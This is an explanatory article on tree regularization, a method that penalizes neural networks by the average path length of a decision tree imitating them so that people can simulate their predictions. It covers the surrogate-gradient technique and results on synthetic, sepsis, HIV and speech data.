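# Tree regularization and the training of deep networks for human simulatability

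## Human simulatability, decision trees and the models involved

A model is human-simulatable if a person can take an input and work out the model's prediction by hand in reasonable time. A person can do this with a short checklist but not with a deep neural network, which turns an input into a prediction through layers of weighted sums with thousands or more adjustable numbers (its weights). Two families of methods aim to produce models that people can simulate, at least approximately. Tree regularization penalizes a network during training when only a large decision tree can imitate it. The human-in-the-loop interpretability prior chooses among accurate models by timing people as they predict the models' outputs.

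The definition of simulatability comes from Lipton (2016), who argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that machine-learning papers used the word "interpretable" for several different things. In the strictest sense, a person can contemplate the entire model at once. Given the input and the model's parameters, the person can "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". Lipton distinguished this from decomposability, where each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning, and from algorithmic transparency, where people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it settles on a unique answer. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these properties. Lipton left the meaning of "reasonable" to judgment, adding that the limits of human cognition might confine the ambiguity to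 several orders of magnitude. A minute and a week differ by four orders of magnitude, so anyone who wants to train for simulatability needs a measurable criterion instead.

A list of important features is not enough to make a neural network human-simulatable. Many explanation tools produce such lists, showing, for example, that blood pressure and age mattered most for a patient's prediction. A reader still cannot compute the prediction from the list, because it leaves out how the values combine. The reader also cannot tell whether the prediction would change if the patient were 70 instead of 60. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) distinguish explanation, which may stop at the features, from simulation, which also needs a procedure for turning them into an output.

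Much of the case for wanting that procedure comes from medicine. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced tree regularization, describes how clinicians could use such a procedure to check each step of a prediction against their own knowledge, see whether a slight change to an input changes the output, and notice when a prediction rests on a bias in the data. Lipton retells a case of such a bias, in which a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment and fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model for triage would have treated patients with asthma less aggressively and put them in danger. Test data from the same source would not have revealed the problem, but a doctor working through the model would reach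 the step where asthma lowers the risk, and could object.

Lipton also makes the opposing argument that winning doctors' trust with a transparent model is a short-term goal, which may conflict with the longer-term goal of better health care if the transparent model predicts less well.

### How a decision tree predicts

Small decision trees are the standard example of a model that people can simulate. A binary decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, each usually comparing one feature with a threshold. An input starts at the root, follows the branch for each answer, and ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction.

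One well-known tree classifies heart-attack patients. In the late 1970s researchers at the University of California, San Diego Medical Center followed 215 such patients and recorded 19 variables for each, according to the American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree*. Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone then built a tree that picks out patients at risk of dying within 30 days with at most three tests. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, give the thresholds:

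1. Is the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours above 91? If not, the patient is at high risk.
2. If it is, is the patient older than 62.5? If not, the risk is low.
3. If so, does the patient have sinus tachycardia (a fast heartbeat with a normal rhythm)? If yes, the risk is high; if no, it is low.

The tree classifies a patient of 58 with a lowest blood pressure of 120 as low risk after two tests. Anyone can do this at a bedside, and Todd and Gigerenzer report that the tree classifies patients more accurately than some rather complex statistical methods. The average path length of a tree, which tree regularization uses as its penalty, is the mean number of tests per input. If 20 patients in 100 stopped at the first test, 50 at the second and 30 at the third, the average path length would be 2.1.

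A large decision tree can still have short paths. One with 255 tests, for example, can take every patient through only eight of them. Lipton therefore suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. Average path length measures only the work per prediction. Lipton also argued that trees are not inherently readable, since a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

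The usual algorithm for fitting a tree is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Breiman and his co-authors published in 1984. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the documentation of the Python library that Wu and colleagues used, describes an optimized version of it. CART starts at the root with all the training cases, tries every feature and every threshold that divides the cases differently, and keeps the split that leaves the two resulting groups purest. Its common measure of impurity is the Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared class shares:

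Gini = 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²

Here pⱼ is the share of cases at the node that belong to class j. Impurity is 0 when all the cases belong to one class and 0.5 when they are divided evenly between two classes. The merit of a split is the parent's impurity minus the average impurity of its two children, weighted by each child's share of the cases.

Suppose that 20 of 100 patients die. The Gini impurity at the root is 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. A test on blood pressure separates 20 patients, of whom 12 die, from 80, of whom 8 die. The two groups have impurities of 0.48 and 0.18, and the weighted average is 0.24, a drop of 0.08. A test on age instead gives two groups of 50 with 15 and 5 deaths, and the average falls only to 0.30. CART selects the blood-pressure test and then repeats the search inside each group. The age test would not correct any classifications, because survivors are the majority in both of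 its groups, but it still lowers the impurity by partly separating the patients who die from those who survive. CART uses impurity because splits that merely minimize errors at each step do not always lead to the best tree.

CART searches greedily, choosing each split without looking ahead. Finding the best possible tree is computationally intractable in general. According to the scikit-learn documentation, practical algorithms cannot guarantee finding it, and small variations in the data can yield a completely different tree. Both weaknesses affect any method that takes measurements from a fitted tree.

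If CART keeps splitting until every leaf is pure, the tree fits chance patterns in the training sample and predicts worse on new cases, which is called overfitting. Pruning shrinks the tree by turning some of its inner nodes into leaves. CART looks for the pruned tree with the lowest value of R(T) + α|T|, where R(T) measures the tree's errors, |T| is its number of leaves and α is the penalty per leaf. Raising α yields progressively smaller trees, and testing them on held-out cases shows which predicts best. In 2017, Wu and colleagues used a simpler method. They tried removing nodes one at a time, starting from the leaves, and kept each removal that lowered the error on validation data.

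Each test in a decision tree uses a single feature, so the tree divides the input space into boxes with sides parallel to the axes. A person can apply a rule such as "high risk if age exceeds blood pressure minus 40" with one subtraction, but a tree can only approximate the rule's slanted boundary in steps, which takes many tests. A function that is easy for people to simulate may therefore need a large tree.

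### Three routes to a readable model

The most direct way to get a model that people can simulate is to choose a simple class of model from the start. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* gives as examples decision trees of limited depth, the GOSDT algorithm, which searches for provably minimal trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for short formulas. The heart-attack tree is another example. It is a standalone tree, meaning that an algorithm fits it directly to the true labels with no network involved. The usual objection is that such simple models are less accurate. Wu and colleagues hold that deep networks predict significantly better than trees or linear models.

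Another approach is to train the network first and then fit a tree that imitates it. In 1996 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that fits a tree to a trained network's outputs instead of the true labels. Ordinary tree algorithms have few training cases left near the leaves. TREPAN can generate artificial cases that satisfy every test on the path to a node and use the network to label them, and in the experiments it considered at least 1,000 cases before every split. It first expands the node where the tree can improve most, measured as the share of inputs that reach the node times the share of those inputs on which the tree and network disagree. Its tests can also take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold".

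Craven and Shavlik judged the trees partly by fidelity, the share of test examples on which the tree and the network predict the same label. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares predictions with the true labels. If a network is right on 80% of cases with two possible labels and a tree matches it on 90%, the tree's accuracy can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. Their experiments covered four tasks and limited each extracted tree to 15 tests. They built the standalone trees with C4.5, a tree algorithm similar to CART.

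| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in tree, C4.5 / TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

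On every task, the extracted trees were less accurate than the networks and more accurate than the standalone trees, although their advantage over the standalone trees was not statistically significant on promoters. Counts of tests somewhat understate the size of TREPAN's trees, since one of its tests can contain several conditions. Counted by conditions, its heart-disease trees were slightly larger than C4.5's (20.8 against 17.5). Craven and Shavlik counted tests and conditions because they found comprehensibility itself problematic to measure, and they did not try the trees on readers. They also acknowledged that in some domains only a very large tree can describe a network with high fidelity.

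Wu and colleagues start from that last difficulty. Ordinary training rewards a network only for fitting the labels, so it does not discourage decision boundaries that a small tree cannot approximate. Someone who extracts a tree afterward may have to choose between a tree too large to use and one that misrepresents the network. The third route therefore changes the training so that the finished network is easier to imitate. The network being trained is called the target network, and the tree that imitates its predictions is called the distilled tree.

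This route can preserve accuracy only if different networks can fit the data about equally well. Wu and colleagues point out that training a deep network can produce many different sets of weights with similar accuracy, and they hope that some of these are simpler than others. Work on simple models gives this hope some support. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) defines the "Rashomon set" as the models in a given class that perform about as well as the best one. It reports that noisy data tend to produce large Rashomon sets, and that large sets correlate with the existence of simple, accurate models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains the link geometrically. If the good models fill a large enough ball in the space of functions, some simpler function, such as a polynomial of lower degree, will probably lie inside it. The argument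 requires enough noise and a simple class that can approximate the complex one well, so the effect may be weaker on problems with little noise.

The same argument could also undermine the third route. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* concludes that black-box models have no performance advantage in many domains, in which case one could fit a simple model directly without training a network. Tree regularization is therefore worthwhile only if training a network leads to simple, accurate functions that direct tree fitting misses, which can be tested by comparison with standalone trees. Wu and colleagues accept that in many domains no network may be both accurate and close to a single small tree, so they tried separate trees for separate regions of the input space.

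### Penalties, scores and sequence models

Regularization means adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes. For a network with weights θ the objective is

Σₙ loss(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λΨ(θ)

where yₙ is the true label of example n, ŷₙ is the network's prediction, Ψ is the penalty and λ, the regularization strength, sets how much the penalty counts against prediction error. At λ = 0 only the labels matter. At a very high λ the network gives up accuracy to keep the penalty low. CART's α plays the same part in pruning.

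The common choices for Ψ are the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty, which is usually the sum of their squares. L1 tends to drive many weights to exactly zero, while L2 keeps all of them small. Either can make a network's decision boundary smoother and so easier to describe, but Wu and colleagues noted in 2017 that neither guarantees this. A network with 300 non-zero weights is sparse by most standards, but a person would still have to do hundreds of multiplications to work out each prediction.

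Wu and colleagues compare predictive quality using the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that predicts hospital deaths with an AUC of 0.75 scores a patient who died above a patient who survived in three out of four pairs. The AUC does not depend on the threshold a hospital sets for raising an alarm.

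Most of their 2017 experiments concern sequences, such as a patient's vital signs hour by hour. A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the steps so far. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a fairly simple version. At each step t it computes a candidate state h̃ₜ from the new input and the old state, and then blends the two:

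hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜh̃ₜ

The update gate zₜ holds values between 0 and 1. When a value is near 0, the old state passes through unchanged, and when it is near 1, the candidate replaces the old state. The reset gate controls how much of the old state enters the candidate. A weighted sum of the state then gives the predicted probability. With 100 numbers in its state, the GRU for the sepsis data has 41,400 parameters, far too many for anyone to work through by hand.

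The hidden Markov model (HMM) is an older and more readable sequence model. It represents the patient as being in one of a small number of unobserved states at each step. The next state depends only on the current one, and each state has its own typical measurements. In effect, the HMM sorts the hours of a hospital stay into clusters, which a clinician can inspect one by one, and a simple classifier predicts the outcome from the state. A few discrete states may miss much of what determines the outcome, so Wu and colleagues also trained a hybrid, the GRU-HMM, in which a GRU corrects the HMM's errors. They applied the complexity penalty only to the GRU.

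## How tree regularization works: the path-length penalty and its trained estimate

Tree regularization penalizes a network by the average path length of a decision tree that imitates it. Wu and colleagues write this penalty as Ω(θ), and training minimizes the prediction loss plus λΩ(θ). For sequences, the prediction loss is a sum over every time step of every example. This loss still depends on the true labels, and the tree affects the objective only through Ω.

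### Computing the penalty

Algorithm 1 in the 2017 paper computes Ω from two things: the network with its current weights, and a reference set of N inputs from the training data. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on every input xₙ and round the predicted probability to a yes-or-no label.
2. Fit a decision tree to the inputs and these labels with scikit-learn's version of CART, then prune it on validation data.
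3. Count the tests that each input passes through on its way to a leaf.
4. Return the average, Ω(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ PathLength(tree, xₙ).

A small tree that Wu and colleagues printed in 2021 shows the calculation. It imitates a GRU that they trained with λ = 1,000 on artificial sequences. The reference set has 5,000 time steps, each with 14 features that are either on or off, numbered from x[0] to x[13]. The tree works as follows:

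- If x[0] is off, predict "no". This settles 2,546 steps after one test.
- Otherwise, if x[3] is off, predict "no". This settles 1,744 steps after two tests.
- Otherwise, predict "no" if x[4] is on and "yes" if it is off. The remaining 710 steps end here, after three tests.

The average path length is therefore

(2,546 × 1 + 1,744 × 2 + 710 × 3) / 5,000 = 8,164 / 5,000 ≈ 1.63 tests.

The 2021 paper also describes path length as the number of nodes from root to leaf. Counting the leaf as a node gives 2.63, which is 1 more than leaving it out. The difference does not affect training, because adding a constant to the penalty leaves its gradient unchanged, but it matters when comparing published figures.

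The values of λ look large because the loss is a sum over all examples, while Ω is a single small number. At λ = 1,000, shortening the average path by one test offsets a 1,000-unit increase in loss, or 0.2 for each of the 5,000 steps. For comparison, a network that gives every step a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 per step. The same λ would have less influence on a larger dataset, so λ values from different tasks are not comparable.

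Ω measures the tree that CART finds, which may not be the shortest one. In 3,532 of the same 5,000 steps, x[3] is off. A tree that tested x[3] first, then x[0], then x[4] would make the same predictions with an average of 1.44 tests instead of 1.63.

The settings for fitting the tree also affect the penalty. Wu and colleagues required every leaf to hold at least 25 training steps in this task, 1,000 in the two medical datasets and 5,000 in the speech data. Suppose a network applies an intricate rule to 500 hours of patient data and a simple rule to the rest. A tree with a minimum leaf size of 1,000 cannot separate those hours into their own leaves, so the intricate rule adds little to the penalty and instead lowers the tree's fidelity to the network.

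Rounding hides further differences between networks, since probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes". Two networks can therefore have the same tree and path length but different AUCs, because AUC depends on how the unrounded probabilities rank the cases.

### Path length or number of nodes

A person working out a prediction by hand carries out only the tests on one path through the tree. Wu and colleagues therefore penalize the average path length rather than the total number of nodes. They argue that a node count might penalize an accurate tree that handles most inputs in a few tests and needs complex logic only for a few outliers.

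The two measures can move in opposite directions, as they do in the trees for the artificial sequences. Wu and colleagues printed these trees for a range of λ values, with the number of steps that reach each test. Adding up those numbers gives the following averages.

| λ | Tests in the tree | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 3.46 |
| 1 | 9 | 2.96 |
| 10 | 12 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 9 | 1.75 |
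| 400 | 5 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.63 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

Between λ = 1 and λ = 10 the tree gained three tests, but its average path became more than one test shorter, mainly because the first test changed. The tree for λ = 1 starts with x[0], which alone is enough to classify about half of the steps, while the tree for λ = 10 starts with x[3], which is enough for 71% of them. The tree with five tests also has a slightly shorter average path than the one with three. A clinician who wanted to read and check the whole tree would probably prefer the smaller ones, but the penalty depends only on average path length. At λ = 10,000 the penalty outweighs everything else and the tree is a single leaf that always predicts "no".

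In 2021 Wu and colleagues also tried penalizing the decision tree's total number of nodes instead of its path length, which they called global node regularization. They trained networks this way on four public datasets about bank marketing, gamma rays, incomes and wine quality. They measured predictive quality with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of predicted positives that are correct and the share of actual positives that the model finds. The node penalty did worse than the path-length penalty and produced few models of medium complexity. As λ rose, training jumped from complex models with high F1 scores to trivial ones with low scores.

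Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons why penalizing path length worked better than penalizing the number of nodes. A limit on nodes constrains the tree more tightly, since a tree with short paths can still branch widely, so a strong node penalty tends to produce trivial trees. The node count also varies more from one set of weights to the next, which makes it harder to estimate during training. However, the comparison was tilted toward path length because they plotted F1 against path length, which only their own penalty directly reduces. The node penalty might have looked better if they had plotted F1 against the number of nodes.

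### Giving the penalty a gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program computes how the objective would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the objective. L1 and L2 penalties fit easily into this procedure because they are simple functions of the weights.

The training program cannot use Ω directly to decide which way to move the weights, because the slope of Ω is zero almost everywhere. A tiny change to one weight usually flips none of the rounded predictions, so CART fits the same tree and the path length does not change. When a prediction does flip, CART may choose different splits, which can make the path length jump, and Ω has no slope at a jump.

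Wu and colleagues therefore train a second network, the surrogate, to estimate Ω. It takes only the target network's weights as input, and outputs the estimated average path length Ω̂(θ). The surrogate is a multi-layer perceptron, with one hidden layer of 25 units in most of the experiments. Unlike CART, it is differentiable, so the program can calculate how the estimate would change with each of the target network's weights and use that in place of the missing gradient.

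Wu and colleagues fit the surrogate by minimizing its squared error over J pairs, plus a small L2 penalty on its own weights ξ:

Σⱼ (Ω(θⱼ) − Ω̂(θⱼ, ξ))² + ε‖ξ‖²

Each θⱼ is a complete set of the target network's weights, and Ω(θⱼ) is the true path length from Algorithm 1. While the target network trains, the surrogate's weights stay fixed and λΩ̂(θ) replaces λΩ(θ) in the objective.

At each gradient step of the training run, the program can save the current weights, fit a tree and record its path length, which gives one pair. Early in training, this yields far too few pairs. To get more, Wu and colleagues drew weight vectors at random and computed the true path length for each. They also trained separate copies of the network without any penalty, from different random starting weights, and used the weights that these copies passed through.

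Pairs collected early in training become outdated as the network changes, so the surrogate learns only from those of the most recent epochs (passes through the training data), along with the added pairs. Wu and colleagues retrained it every 50 epochs for the artificial sequences and every 25 for the medical and speech data. They typically used 50 pairs for artificial tasks and 100 for real ones, and each retraining on the real tasks went through the pairs 5,000 times.

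Wu and colleagues checked these measures by plotting the surrogate's estimates against the true path length over 300 epochs. The estimates tracked it much better with retraining and added pairs. They report that the added pairs made it possible to regularize networks with hundreds of units, which they consider enough for many problems in healthcare. When they later trained several surrogates at once for regional tree regularization, they replaced the random weight vectors with blends of recent weights.

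### Where the estimate fails

A surrogate with too much capacity overfits. When Wu and colleagues raised the number of hidden units from 25 to 100, the surrogate predicted path length extremely well for a few iterations but then quickly lost accuracy. A larger surrogate can fit the recorded pairs more closely without learning how path length changes as training updates the weights.

The estimate also becomes less accurate between retrainings. This happens faster at higher learning rates, because larger gradient steps quickly move the network away from even the most recent weights the surrogate was trained on. Gradient descent can make the error worse, because it moves the weights toward values where the estimate is low, whether or not the true path length is low there. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method lacks the theoretical guarantees of L1 and L2 penalties. They argue that the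 next retraining removes such errors, because the misjudged weights are added to the surrogate's training data with their true path length. They report little variation in the final models over several runs, which supports this argument for the networks they tried.

The size of the surrogate's input is a harder problem. The surrogate has fewer units than the target network but many more weights, so it is "much smaller", as Wu and colleagues describe it, only in its units. Its input contains every weight of the target network, and a hidden layer of 25 units needs 25 weights for each of them. The network in their simplest task has about 11,400 weights, so its surrogate has about 285,000. For the sepsis GRU, with 41,400 parameters, the surrogate needs more than a million, and it has to learn them from 100 recorded pairs plus whatever pairs the researchers add. The estimate can still be useful,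 since it only has to be accurate near the current weights. But doubling the number of weights in the target network doubles the size of the surrogate, and modern networks, with millions or billions of weights, are far too large for this to be practical.

Different weights can also define the same function. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the order of the weights but none of the predictions. The distilled tree stays the same, but the surrogate receives a different input. Pairs from random restarts may therefore do little to improve the surrogate's estimates in the region where the target network is training.

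### Alternatives to the surrogate, and running time

Wu and colleagues tried to do without a surrogate. They estimated the gradient by making small changes to the weights and measuring the effect on path length. They also tried search algorithms such as Nelder–Mead, which compares the objective at a set of points and repeatedly moves the worst one. They found that these methods either required an unreasonable amount of computation or were prone to getting stuck in solutions that depended on the starting weights, which made the results difficult to reproduce.

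Wu and colleagues report that fitting a tree to 1,000 examples with 10 features takes 15.3 microseconds, and that the time grows in proportion to F × N log N for F features and N examples. These figures imply that fitting one tree to the sepsis data, with 35 features and about 100,000 patient-hours, takes roughly 9 milliseconds. Changing each of the GRU's 41,400 parameters in turn and fitting a new tree each time would therefore take more than six minutes for a single gradient step. Most of those changes would flip no predictions and so would give no information.

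The surrogate takes much less computation. On the TIMIT speech data, with one Intel Core i5 processor, an epoch with tree regularization took 3,977 seconds when it included retraining the surrogate, compared with 2,116 for the same kind of GRU with an L2 penalty. Retraining happens only once in 25 epochs, so the average is 2,191 seconds per epoch, about 4% more than with L2. On the sepsis data, the relative increase was larger, with an epoch that included retraining taking 2,015 seconds, compared with 822 with L2.

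The 4% figure assumes that epochs without retraining take no longer than ordinary ones, but later measurements by Wu and colleagues contradict this. Over 100 trials on the sepsis data with a newer setup, an epoch without retraining took 5.9 seconds with global tree regularization, about two and a half times as long as the 2.4 seconds with an L2 penalty. They attribute the increase to computing the surrogate's estimate during training. Each retraining, including the time to obtain the new pairs, took another 21 seconds. For models of this size the delay is a minor drawback, although users also have to repeat the training at many values of λ to find a good compromise.

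### The parabola task

Wu and colleagues first tested the method on two-dimensional points, where the decision boundary is easy to draw. They sampled 500 points with x and y coordinates between 0 and 1 and labeled a point positive if it lay above the parabola y = 5(x − 0.5)² + 0.4. They then flipped 10% of the labels in a band around the curve to encourage overfitting, and held out 30% of the points for testing. They deliberately used a larger network than the task needed, with hidden layers of 100, 100 and 10 units.

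They trained this network with L1, L2 and tree penalties over a wide range of λ. They then used Algorithm 1 to measure each trained network's path length and plotted it against the AUC on the test points. Among networks with average path lengths between 0 and 5, the tree-regularized ones had higher AUCs than the others. No L1 or L2 network had both short paths and good predictions at any λ they tried.

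The result follows from the shapes of the plotted boundaries. Strong L1 and L2 penalties flattened the boundary into a nearly straight line, which cannot follow a parabola. L1 boundaries had sharper corners than L2 boundaries. Tree regularization produced a boundary of horizontal and vertical segments, so the positive region looked like a box or a few steps. A rule such as "positive if x is between 0.2 and 0.8 and y is above 0.6" takes three tests and captures much of the area above the parabola.

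The task shows that the surrogate's gradient can reshape a network's boundary as intended. It is weaker evidence that people find the result easier to follow, because the complexity measure is the same quantity that tree regularization minimizes. A slanted straight line, for example, is a simple rule but scores badly on this measure.

### The signal-and-noise task

For the second task, Wu and colleagues generated 100 artificial sequences of 50 steps each. They designed the task so that neither logistic regression on the features alone nor a model using only the hidden states could separate the two labels perfectly. Seven of the 14 features at each step come from a "signal" hidden Markov model with five states, and the other seven come from an independent "noise" model that doesn't affect the label. The label is positive when the signal model is in its first state and x[0] is on. The network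 receives the features but not the state, so it has to infer the state from the features at the current and earlier steps.

The supplement to the 2017 paper lists the test AUC and a path length for each model. The rows below include GRUs with a hidden state of size 20 and hybrids that combine a five-state HMM with a GRU of size 15.

| Model | λ | AUC | Reported path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | – | 0.918 | 17.3 |
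| Standalone tree | – | 0.921 | 29.4 |
| HMM | – | 0.936 | 25.6 |
| GRU | 0 | 0.934 | 37.1 |
| GRU | 200 | 0.948 | 26.8 |
| GRU | 7,000 | 0.944 | 22.5 |
| GRU | 9,000 | 0.906 | 9.1 |
| GRU | 10,000 | 0.828 | 3.4 |
| GRU-HMM | 0 | 0.949 | 36.7 |
| GRU-HMM | 500 | 0.958 | 5.2 |
| GRU-HMM | 5,000 | 0.954 | 1.9 |
| GRU-HMM | 7,000 | 0.936 | 0.0 |

The path lengths in this table cannot be average numbers of tests. The 14 features are binary, so no path needs to test a feature twice or run more than 14 tests, yet the table reports values above 20 for several models. The printed trees have much shorter paths, and even the one for λ = 0.1 averages only 3.46 tests. Wu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The column probably still ranks the models roughly by complexity, but it does not show how many tests a person would have to carry out. The same doubt applies to their statement that, on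 this task, tree-regularized GRUs reach an AUC near 0.9 at a path length of 10, while L1- and L2-regularized GRUs need more than 25.

A moderate penalty of λ = 200 raised the GRU's AUC from 0.934 to 0.948. Regularization usually helps when a flexible network has only 100 sequences to learn from. The reported path length fell only modestly until λ = 7,000. At λ = 9,000 it was less than half as long, but the AUC had dropped to 0.906, below both logistic regression and the large standalone tree in the table. But Wu and colleagues also fitted smaller standalone trees, and in their plots these did worse than tree-regularized GRUs of similar path length.

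The three-test tree from λ = 1,000 only approximates the process that generated the data, although Wu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it "recovers the true generative process". The tree predicts "yes" when x[0] and x[3] are on and x[4] is off, whereas the true rule requires x[0] to be on and the hidden state to be the first one. In that state x[4] is always off, but x[3] is on only half of the time, so the tree misses about half of the true positives. It also gives some false alarms, because the second state produces the same pattern a quarter of the time. Calculating from the probabilities that Wu and colleagues used to generate the data, the tree is right on about 90% of steps in the long run, compared with about 85% for always answering "no".

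The tree tests only the features of the current step, and its rule is the most accurate one possible given those features. Any improvement has to come from information about earlier steps, which only the GRU can use. A GRU that uses this information well can make different predictions for two steps with identical features, but the tree-fitting algorithm cannot distinguish that difference from noise. This may be part of why the tree for λ = 0.1 contains many tests on the irrelevant noise features. A strong penalty may therefore reduce the network's use of earlier steps, even though using them is the main reason to choose a recurrent network. For a GRU of size 20 on this task, the distilled tree and the network agreed on 88% of test examples.

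The hybrid model partly avoids this conflict, because the HMM keeps track of the past and the penalty applies only to the GRU. At λ = 5,000 the hybrid still had an AUC of 0.954, with a reported path length of 1.9. At λ = 7,000 the path length was zero and the AUC equaled that of the HMM alone, so the GRU contributed nothing. But these path lengths exclude the HMM. To reproduce the hybrid's prediction, a person would also have to update the probabilities of five hidden states at every step, which is far more arithmetic than answering two yes-or-no questions.

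## Tests on sepsis, HIV and speech data: how much accuracy is lost as the tree shrinks

Wu and colleagues tested how much the tree penalty reduces accuracy on real data by training GRUs on two collections of medical records and one of recorded speech, with penalties from very weak to very strong. In their 2017 abstract, they describe the models as easier to simulate "without sacrificing predictive power". The full results in the supplement support that claim for moderate penalties but not for the strongest ones.

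### The three datasets

The sepsis data cover 11,786 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Each patient has 35 vital signs and laboratory results per hour, for 15 hours on average. The GRU predicts five yes-or-no outcomes at every hour: death in hospital, death within 90 days, mechanical ventilation, and two outcomes for the median and maximum dose of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. One network with 100 hidden units makes all five predictions, and each outcome has its own distilled tree. Wu and colleagues report using 7,070 patients for training, 1,769 for validation and 294 for testing. The 294 is probably a misprint for 2,947, which would bring the total to 11,786.

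The HIV data come from the EuResist Integrated Database and cover 53,236 patients. Each step is the four to six months between hospital visits, and the average patient has 14 steps. The 40 features include blood counts and viral load (the amount of virus in the blood). The 15 outcomes include whether a therapy pushed the virus below the detection limit, whether the count of CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV destroys) fell to a dangerous level, and whether the patient had trouble taking the drugs as prescribed (poor adherence). The training set has 37,618 patients, the validation set 7,632 and the test set 7,986.

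TIMIT is a set of recordings in which 630 speakers of American English each read ten sentences. The network has to detect stop sounds, such as "b" and "g", which speakers make by briefly blocking the flow of air. Recordings average 614 steps, each with 26 features that summarize the sound's spectrum and how fast it is changing. Of the 6,303 recordings, 3,697 are for training, 925 for validation and 1,681 for testing.

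### The comparison with L1, L2 and standalone trees

For each task, Wu and colleagues trained GRUs of one size with a tree, L1 or L2 penalty at many values of λ. As in the parabola task, they plotted each finished network's test AUC against its path length. They also fitted standalone trees with various minimum leaf sizes. In the plots, tree-regularized GRUs have the highest AUC where paths are short, and the 2017 paper gives these gains:

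| Task | Gain in AUC | Path lengths where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.05–0.10 | 2–10 |
| HIV, low CD4 count | 0.03–0.15 | 10–15 |
| HIV, poor adherence | 0.03–0.05 | 19–25 |
| TIMIT stop sounds | 0.05–0.10 | 20–30 |

Every method did poorly on adherence at path lengths below 19. The elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties, followed the same trend as either penalty alone, though the paper does not show those results.

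Wu and colleagues changed the ranges somewhat in 2021, reporting gains of 0.05 to 0.15 at path lengths of 20 to 30 for both sepsis and speech. Those path lengths cannot apply to every sepsis outcome, since the plot for ventilation ends at about 12.5 in both papers. In 2017 they wrote that tree regularization "usually" reaches a combination of high AUC and short paths that standalone trees cannot, and in 2021 they extended this claim to all tasks.

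These plots omit an obvious alternative, training a smaller network without a tree penalty. The supplement lists many such networks, so readers can make that comparison there. It does not list the L1 and L2 models, so the plots are the only evidence for those.

### Sepsis: a plateau and then a collapse

The table below gives selected sepsis results from the supplement of Wu and colleagues, with the AUC for three of the five outcomes. The path length is the total across all five trees. For models other than trees, it is measured on a tree trained to match the model's predictions.

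| Model | λ | Death in hospital | Ventilation | Median vasopressor dose | Total path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | – | 0.698 | 0.824 | 0.739 | 32.5 |
| Standalone tree | – | 0.702 | 0.851 | 0.744 | 76.2 |
| GRU, 5 units | 0 | 0.736 | 0.880 | 0.787 | 45.4 |
| GRU, 25 units | 0 | 0.758 | 0.890 | 0.811 | 62.0 |
| GRU, 100 units | 0 | 0.733 | 0.878 | 0.798 | 94.2 |
| GRU, 100 units | 70 | 0.736 | 0.881 | 0.799 | 61.0 |
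| GRU, 100 units | 300 | 0.721 | 0.868 | 0.768 | 54.2 |
| GRU, 100 units | 2,000 | 0.723 | 0.834 | 0.762 | 48.2 |
| GRU, 100 units | 5,000 | 0.655 | 0.675 | 0.667 | 26.1 |
| GRU, 100 units | 7,000 | 0.606 | 0.657 | 0.623 | 20.2 |
| GRU, 100 units | 8,000 | 0.530 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 13.4 |

With a moderate penalty of λ = 70, the 100-unit GRU's total path length is about a third lower than without a penalty, and its AUC is slightly higher on all five outcomes. At λ = 2,000, the path length is about half the original, and the AUC has dropped by 0.045 for ventilation but only 0.01 for death in hospital. The predictions get much worse between λ = 2,000 and λ = 5,000. At λ = 5,000, the GRU does worse on every outcome than logistic regression, whose predictions a person could work out with 35 multiplications and a sum.

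With the strongest penalty, λ = 8,000, the network predicts at about the level of chance, but the total path length is still 13.4. A tree would need no tests to imitate a network that always gave the same answer, so the predictions became useless before they became trivial to imitate.

Gaps of one or two hundredths in this table may be due to chance, because the supplement gives one figure for each setting and no margin of error. For example, the AUC for death in hospital is 0.712 at λ = 20 and 0.736 at λ = 70, although there is no obvious reason for a stronger penalty to improve it by that much.

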